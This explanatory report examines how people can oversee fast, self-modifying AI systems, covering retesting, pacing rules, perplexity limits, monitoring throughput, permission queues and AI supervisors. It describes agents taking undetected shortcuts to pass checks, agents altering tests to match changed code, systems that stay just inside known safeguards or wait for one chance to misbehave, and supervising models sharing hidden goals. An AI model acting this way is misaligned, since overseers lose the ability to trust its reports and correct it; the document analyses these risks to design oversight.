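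A similar doubt applies to Anthropic, whose models began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025. In a late addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger notes that OpenAI's models had a similar acceleration in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. That acceleration came with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic may have had the same acceleration later. METR researchers examined the question from inside the company, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative.

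Even if AI greatly accelerated research, only part of AI progress would speed up. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware improves 1.5-fold, investment in it grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient, which multiplies to about 11-fold growth. If AI doubled the pace of work on algorithms, their yearly factor would rise from 3 to 9 and the total to about 34. On a logarithmic scale, overall progress would be 45% faster. The total would rise further if AI also improved the hardware.

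### A test certifies one version

A safety test covers only the version tested, and the Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 versions in about two weeks, or one every four hours. To be 95% sure of catching a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs, supervisors would have to run each version 3,000 times, for a total of 240,000 runs.

Supervisors would not have to run the full tests on every version if the versions stayed in an isolated environment. Zhang and colleagues ran all their agents in one, with strict time limits and a complete record of which agent made which change. There, supervisors can run quick checks on every version and fully test only the one they plan to release. They can also take a checksum of the released files, a short number that almost certainly changes if any part of them does, to confirm that the version in service is the one they tested.

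This approach fails when a system modifies itself while in use, as an agent that writes its own tools does. Testing the model alone is also not enough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of the tasks when run in one program and 59.5% in another, with the same weights. A supervisor who had tested it only in the first program would have badly underestimated what it could do.

Repeated testing creates another difficulty, because a process that keeps the versions which pass will also keep those that pass by luck. Suppose a test misses a certain dangerous fault 5% of the time. One faulty version has a 5% chance of getting through. If the process produces 80 faulty versions and tests each one independently, the chance that at least one gets through is

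1 − 0.95⁸⁰ = 0.98

Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmarks leave out safety, the process could amplify harmful tendencies over many generations. They found no harmful behaviour in their own agents. They suggest selecting for safety as well, and perhaps keeping one part of the system that the system cannot modify, with the power to evaluate the rest and stop it.

The tests increasingly come from AI. According to Import AI, AI companies use models to write code, write tests for it and check it. This lets the companies test more versions, but a model may miss the same faults when it checks code as when it writes it. Supervisors can reduce this risk by using a different model to check the code and by writing some of the tests themselves.

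### A wait before each new model builds the next

Several proposals from late 2026 aim to give safety testing time to catch up. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed rules for legislation, including one that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for internal AI research. Amodei compares the wait to the control rod in a nuclear reactor.

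Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37, while Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These numbers depend on an uncertain forecast, but the same reasoning applies to any forecast where successive models are close in ability.

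Other critics think the approach is too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Since the United States is not that far ahead of China, this would require an international agreement, and Lifland wants an immediate pause to help bring one about. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

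The wait would partly help with retesting, since it would keep a new model out of the research process while people examined it. But a fixed number of days doesn't guarantee that the examination is finished or that its results are good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the rules that would be needed to ensure both, including required risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. The wait would also do little about an existing model that kept improving the program around it.

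### Limits on capability, and how to measure it

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. Unlike a fixed wait, such a limit would hold until the safeguards were in place.

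Any limit has to be defined by something measurable, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity. Any company can calculate it before a model has learned to use tools or follow instructions, and it has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data but criticised the use of pretraining loss as the measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage where models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Loss is also easy to manipulate, and limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. OpenAI's models support the first point. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*,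 notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit at GPT-4's level of perplexity would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released over the next three years.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much AI progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. In a study of 19 reasoning models with public weights, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity and by 13.3 points a year at the frontier. If leading commercial models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, such a limit could at most halve the rate of progress. The reduction could be smaller, because if pretraining were restricted, companies might do more work on the stages the limit doesn't cover.

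Ivanov also gives an extreme example of manipulation. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, however capable the model is. A company could use a subtler version of this trick to hide its progress unless inspectors could examine the model.

Perplexity is a particularly poor measure of self-modification. The Darwin Gödel Machine went from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench without changing any weights, so its base model's perplexity stayed the same. A limit would have to apply to the model together with its program, tools and notes to cover such a change, and inspectors would have to measure the combination again after each significant change.

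## Can people supervise a system that works much faster than they do?

Inspectors need time to measure a system again after every significant change, and a fast system leaves them little of it. They may not even manage to read what it writes. A model running at 750 tokens a second, the top speed of OpenAI's Ultrafast service, produces about 16 million words in an eight-hour day:

750 tokens per second × 28,800 seconds × 0.75 words per token = 16.2 million words

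One person reading four words a second would need 1,125 hours, or about 28 working weeks, to read the model's 16.2 million words. If the operator paused the model until one person had read everything it had written so far, it could run for less than three and a half minutes in each eight-hour day.

Ordinary speeds are not much easier to keep up with. A person would need two working weeks to read what one instance produces in a day at 54 tokens a second. A company running a thousand instances at that speed would produce 2,000 working weeks of reading every day, so the number of instances can matter more than the speed of each.

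Supervisors can read a sample instead. Someone who reads all day gets through 0.7% of what one fast model writes, so a random sample of that size has a 0.7% chance of including any particular harmful passage. If a hundred harmful passages are scattered through the day's output, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 51%. Sampling can therefore reveal harmful behavior that a model repeats often, but it will probably miss a single dangerous act.

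The other difficulty is responding in time. The table converts a supervisor's delay into thinking time for the system.

| Time before a person responds | System 10 times faster | System 100 times faster | System 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 10 minutes | 1.7 hours | 17 hours | 69 days |
| 8 hours | 3.3 days | 33 days | 9 years |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | 1.9 years | 192 years |

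No existing system thinks 10,000 times faster than people. The speeds in the other two columns are closer to what today's hardware can do, though output speed is only a rough guide to speed of thought. Seventeen extra hours of thought also help little if the system must wait for a laboratory result before its next step, but they may be enough to finish a job done entirely in software.

### Auditing, monitoring and steering in one laboratory

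Passi and Singh observed a team of biologists and computer scientists testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary laboratory work using methods scientists would accept. The team ran the agents under fixed conditions and examined their outputs and logs afterwards.

In one task, an agent had to use data from videos to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light near them was on and off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only by going back through the agent's steps. With a less typical fly, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

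Auditing afterwards worked here, but it is slow. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. To answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read. Asking an agent to explain itself afterwards is a poor substitute for an audit, because the explanation may be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

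Monitoring is meant to catch a failure while the agent is still working. In another task, agents had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (foot on the ground) or "swing" (foot in the air). The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, used a graph of the two front legs as a quick check. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't do this, something has already gone wrong. A second graph showed each leg's speed and the cut-off between stance and swing.

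A person can check graphs like these in seconds but can miss a serious error. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero while MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without allowing for this shifts every label by one video frame. The code still runs, and the legs still appear to alternate in the graphs.

The case is only indirect evidence about live monitoring, since the team did not watch the agents continuously. Live monitoring would be harder, because the supervisor has to interpret information while the agent is changing its plan. If an agent worked 100 times as fast as a person, it could do 50 minutes of human work while the supervisor looked at a graph for 30 seconds.

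Steering means setting limits and giving guidance before the agent starts. The team debated how much of the method to include in the instructions. A minimal prompt contained the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. The project's supervisor worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task, leaving the agent to assemble an answer people had already worked out. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt used more tokens and so cost more.

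Anyone who delegates work faces the same dilemma. An agent given vague instructions will choose its own method, but the supervisor can't write complete instructions without foreseeing every mistake. Somebody could have told the agent to average each fly separately, but only after realising that it might not.

The agents' speed didn't cause any of these failures. The agent with the fly data would have fooled anyone who looked only at its answer, even if it had worked at human speed. But faster agents give supervisors more such answers to check and less time for each. The cases come from one laboratory, and they illustrate how oversight can fail but don't show how often it does.

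They also show how much supervision depends on expertise, since Ryo's graph helps only someone who knows how flies walk. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that supervisors lose this expertise when machines take over the work that teaches it. For example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may become worse at noticing what is missing from them. The article cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated aid was wrong, although they had the information to catch the mistake. These studies are good evidence that people trust automation too readily, but the claim that supervisors' skills are already fading rests mostly on argument. The proposed remedy, regular practice without the system, is sensible either way.

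### More results than people can check

Many scientists already report that testing ideas holds them up more than it used to. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while about 25% had a smaller one.

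Checking also uses up some of the time saved. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking its output. For 46%, checking takes more than a quarter of the saving, which is more than an hour and three quarters for someone who saves seven hours. These are the scientists' own estimates, and the survey recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

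In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from academic scientists using ChatGPT and found that the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. They did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise, which is a sensible use of limited time. They may also have checked some of the other answers outside the chat.

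Software teams sometimes no longer have time to check changes to their code. Programmers usually read one another's changes before adding them to a shared program. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, explains that this used to work because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Coding agents now write code faster than engineers can read it. Osmani cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As their teams went from using AI a little to using it heavily, the median review came to take more than five times as long, and the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose by 31%. Faros sells tools for managing this problem, so it has an interest in the result. Still, Osmani's interpretation that reviewers could not keep up, and that no team chose to give up reviewing, is plausible.

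### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. This episode, known as the flash crash, is a useful precedent because automated systems did much of the trading and people had to supervise them at human speed.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the official account by two US regulators. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that track the S&P 500 share index. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. This created a feedback loop, because heavier trading made the program sell faster even if that trading was a reaction to falling prices.

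By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and standing offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers halted trading for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to recover.

No person could have made that decision in time. A person can read about 20 words in five seconds, and an official would have had to notice the fall, judge that it was an error and order a halt. The exchange had instead set a rule in advance that stopped trading when waiting orders would have moved the price by more than six index points, or roughly half a percent.

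Speed was only part of the problem, though. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Somebody at the fund could have switched it off during those nineteen minutes. Traders elsewhere could see prices and volumes but not who was behind each order, so they could not quickly find the cause. Regulators took 12 days to produce preliminary findings on the crash and nearly five months to produce full ones, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

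Other fast traders did not stop the fall in prices. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every trade in these contracts and found that high-frequency traders, the fastest and most active group, kept to the same trading pattern during the fall as on the three previous days. Together, all the short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000.

The five-second pause also covered only one market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes the automatic halts that regulators added in response. From June 2010, trading in a share stopped for five minutes if its price moved sharply within a five-minute period. This rule halted trading only after a trade had crossed the limit, so one mistaken trade could trigger it.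 In 2012 regulators approved a replacement that blocks trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price does not return to the band within 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Regulators also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market to falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in a day.

The halts suit supervision well because people can take their time choosing the rules, and machines then apply them at machine speed. But the comparison fails for a system that can anticipate its safeguards. The fund's program didn't try to avoid the exchange's limits, but a system that understood them could stay just inside them. If a share's band is 5% either way, someone who pushed the price down by 4% every five minutes would never leave the band, yet the price would be 39% lower after an hour. The market-wide halts do catch slow declines, because they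 measure from the previous day's close, but they track the index rather than individual shares.

Exchanges also have advantages that most supervisors of AI lack. All trading in the futures contracts passed through one exchange, so a halt there stopped all of it. The exchange could also watch a single number, the price. An AI agent may work through many services at once, and its supervisors have no single number they can use to tell whether it is doing what its users want. A system waiting for one opportunity to misbehave might also act normally until then, in which case no threshold for halting it would help.

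### Results that people can trust without reading them

Some results are hard to produce but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes some searching, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The check depends only on the answer, so supervisors don't need to follow the search, however fast it was.

Computer-checked proofs extend this idea to very large projects. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A person reading one line a second, full-time,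 would need nearly six years to read them all.

Nobody has to read the agents' proofs, because Lean's kernel, a small program that applies fixed logical rules, checks every step. An invalid step fails whether the agents were careless, fast or trying to mislead anyone. People check proofs less reliably. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a flaw in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important part of the classification, and used a different route. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, notes that the theorem was true even though its proof was wrong.

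People still have to check that the theorem in the computer is the one they meant. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If somebody accidentally wrote the condition as "n is greater than 2 and less than 2", no number would satisfy it, so the statement would be trivially true and the kernel would accept a proof of a few lines. Definitions can also mislead. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, which have no negatives.

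How much people have to check therefore depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, not on the length of the proof. Fermat's theorem can be stated in one line of ordinary mathematics. The classification is harder to check because its statement refers to several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. A reader has to confirm that each is defined correctly, which is still far less work than checking 43 million lines.

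Most work has no equivalent of the kernel. Hall contrasts a proof with a prediction of a protein's function, which somebody has to test in a living system. Software falls in between, because automatic tests can check thousands of lines in seconds, but only for behaviour that somebody thought to specify. The tests also have to stay out of the agent's control. Osmani warns programmers to read changes to tests more carefully than changes to code, because an agent may alter what a program does and then alter the test to match.

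### Slowing down and asking permission

Operators can choose how fast a system runs, for example by using a model's standard service at 54 tokens a second instead of the fast one at 750. They can also pause the system, which removes its speed advantage until it resumes. But a pause has to begin before the harm does, so pauses work best on a schedule or under a rule, such as a halt after every hour or whenever the system's spending passes a limit.

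Another option is to let the system think at full speed but require permission for irreversible acts, such as deleting records, transferring money or sending a message outside the organisation. OpenAI describes something similar in its own use of Ultrafast. When one of its services fails, the model reads logs, looks for the cause and helps prepare a fix, while engineers "remain responsible for judgment and deployment". The company gets most of the benefit of speed from the analysis, and the model's mistakes don't affect the service until an engineer acts on them.

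Permission works only if requests arrive slowly enough. Suppose that a reviewer needs ten minutes on average for each one, and so can handle six an hour. If requests arrive at random and review times vary randomly around the average, queueing theory gives the mean time from a request to a decision:

waiting time in hours = 1 / (reviews possible per hour − requests per hour)

With three requests an hour, the system waits 20 minutes on average. With five it waits an hour, and with 5.9 it waits ten hours. At six or more, the queue grows without limit unless the reviewer spends less time on each request, which is how approval becomes a formality. A faster system can generate more requests, so designers have to require approval for only a few important actions. Osmani recommends a similar division for software, with a glance at minor settings changes and several kinds of review for anything that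 handles payments.

Deciding which acts are irreversible is difficult. Publishing a file looks reversible until somebody has copied it, and a hundred small payments can add up to a large one. A delay can help in doubtful cases. If outgoing messages wait an hour, a supervisor can cancel them without approving each one, but still has to notice which ones are wrong.

Somebody must also have the authority to act. Passi and Singh recommend deciding in advance who can halt an agent, withdraw its passwords or require it to redo its work. If a supervisor notices a problem at once but takes a day to find the manager who can stop the system, a system that thinks 100 times faster than people will have had the equivalent of more than three months of human thinking time.

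### Competition punishes delay

The main objection to all these measures is that careful companies will lose to faster ones. Hendrycks's story of firms that gradually drop their checks is speculative, but the Faros figures show something like it beginning in ordinary software work. Passi and Singh add that the market often rewards agents that finish a job smoothly over agents whose work people can inspect.

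Companies have some reason to pay for checking because mistakes cost them money, but they compare the price of a review with their own losses, not everyone's. Suppose a review costs $1 million a year and prevents an accident that would otherwise have a 1% chance of happening each year. If the accident would cost the company $50 million, its expected loss is $500,000 a year, and dropping the review saves it money. If the accident would also cost other people $1 billion, their expected loss is $10 million a year, and the review is clearly worth having. Competition adds to the pressure to drop the review because a rival that does so can charge less.

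Rules that apply to everyone remove this advantage. When a stock exchange halts trading in a share, no trader gains by refusing to stop. Liability could have a similar effect by making the company pay the $10 million. Both approaches need someone who can enforce them, and a national regulator cannot slow down a competitor abroad. Proposals to slow AI development face the same difficulty.

The objection is weaker where delay does little harm. A company will rarely lose a customer by waiting an hour before it lets an agent delete its archives, but it may lose its whole system if it waits that long to respond to a cyberattack. Defenders facing an attack will want machines to act first and people to review the action later. Supervisors can still insist that the automatic response be reversible, such as disconnecting a computer instead of erasing it.

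### Supervision by other AI systems

Another AI system can supervise at speeds people cannot match. Because a model reads much faster than it writes, one supervising model could keep up with several working ones and pass only the suspicious cases to people.

Even a very accurate supervisor would leave people with a lot to do. Suppose a group of agents takes a million actions in a day and ten of them are harmful. The supervisor catches 95% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on one harmless action in a thousand. People then receive about 1,010 alarms, of which nine or ten are real. Investigating them at ten minutes each takes 168 hours, a full day's work for 21 people, who find nothing wrong 99% of the time. They would soon be tempted to approve everything. Cutting false alarms to one in 100,000 harmless actions would reduce the work to about three hours, so avoiding false alarms matters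 as much as catching harmful actions.

The larger problem is that people may not be able to trust the supervisor. A supervising model may miss the same problems as the models it watches, as with code that AI both writes and checks. Two supervisors that each miss 5% of harmful actions would together miss 0.25% if their errors were independent, but 5% if they missed the same actions. A model might also have goals of its own, and a supervisor with the same goals would not be a safeguard.

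Using different supervisors seems to help. Osmani reports an experiment in which an engineer ran four AI review tools on 146 sets of changes to real software. Of the 617 places that the tools flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one of the four, so each tool found possible problems that the others missed. But because the tools rarely flagged the same place, there are probably also many faults that none of them found. Some of the flags may have been false alarms, which would make the tools look more different than they are.

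People can test a supervisor by planting faults and counting how many it finds. If they plant 300 faults and the supervisor catches them all, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of faults of that kind. The test covers only the faults that people think of, and it doesn't work if the supervisor can tell a planted fault from a real one.

If another AI system checks the supervisor, people still need a way to check that system. The chain of checkers has to end with a person or with something simple enough for people to check completely. Lean's kernel is a fast supervisor that mathematicians trust because it is small and only checks proofs, using fixed rules. An AI supervisor can judge a far wider range of work, but it consists of billions of numbers set by training, and people can assess it only by how it behaves.
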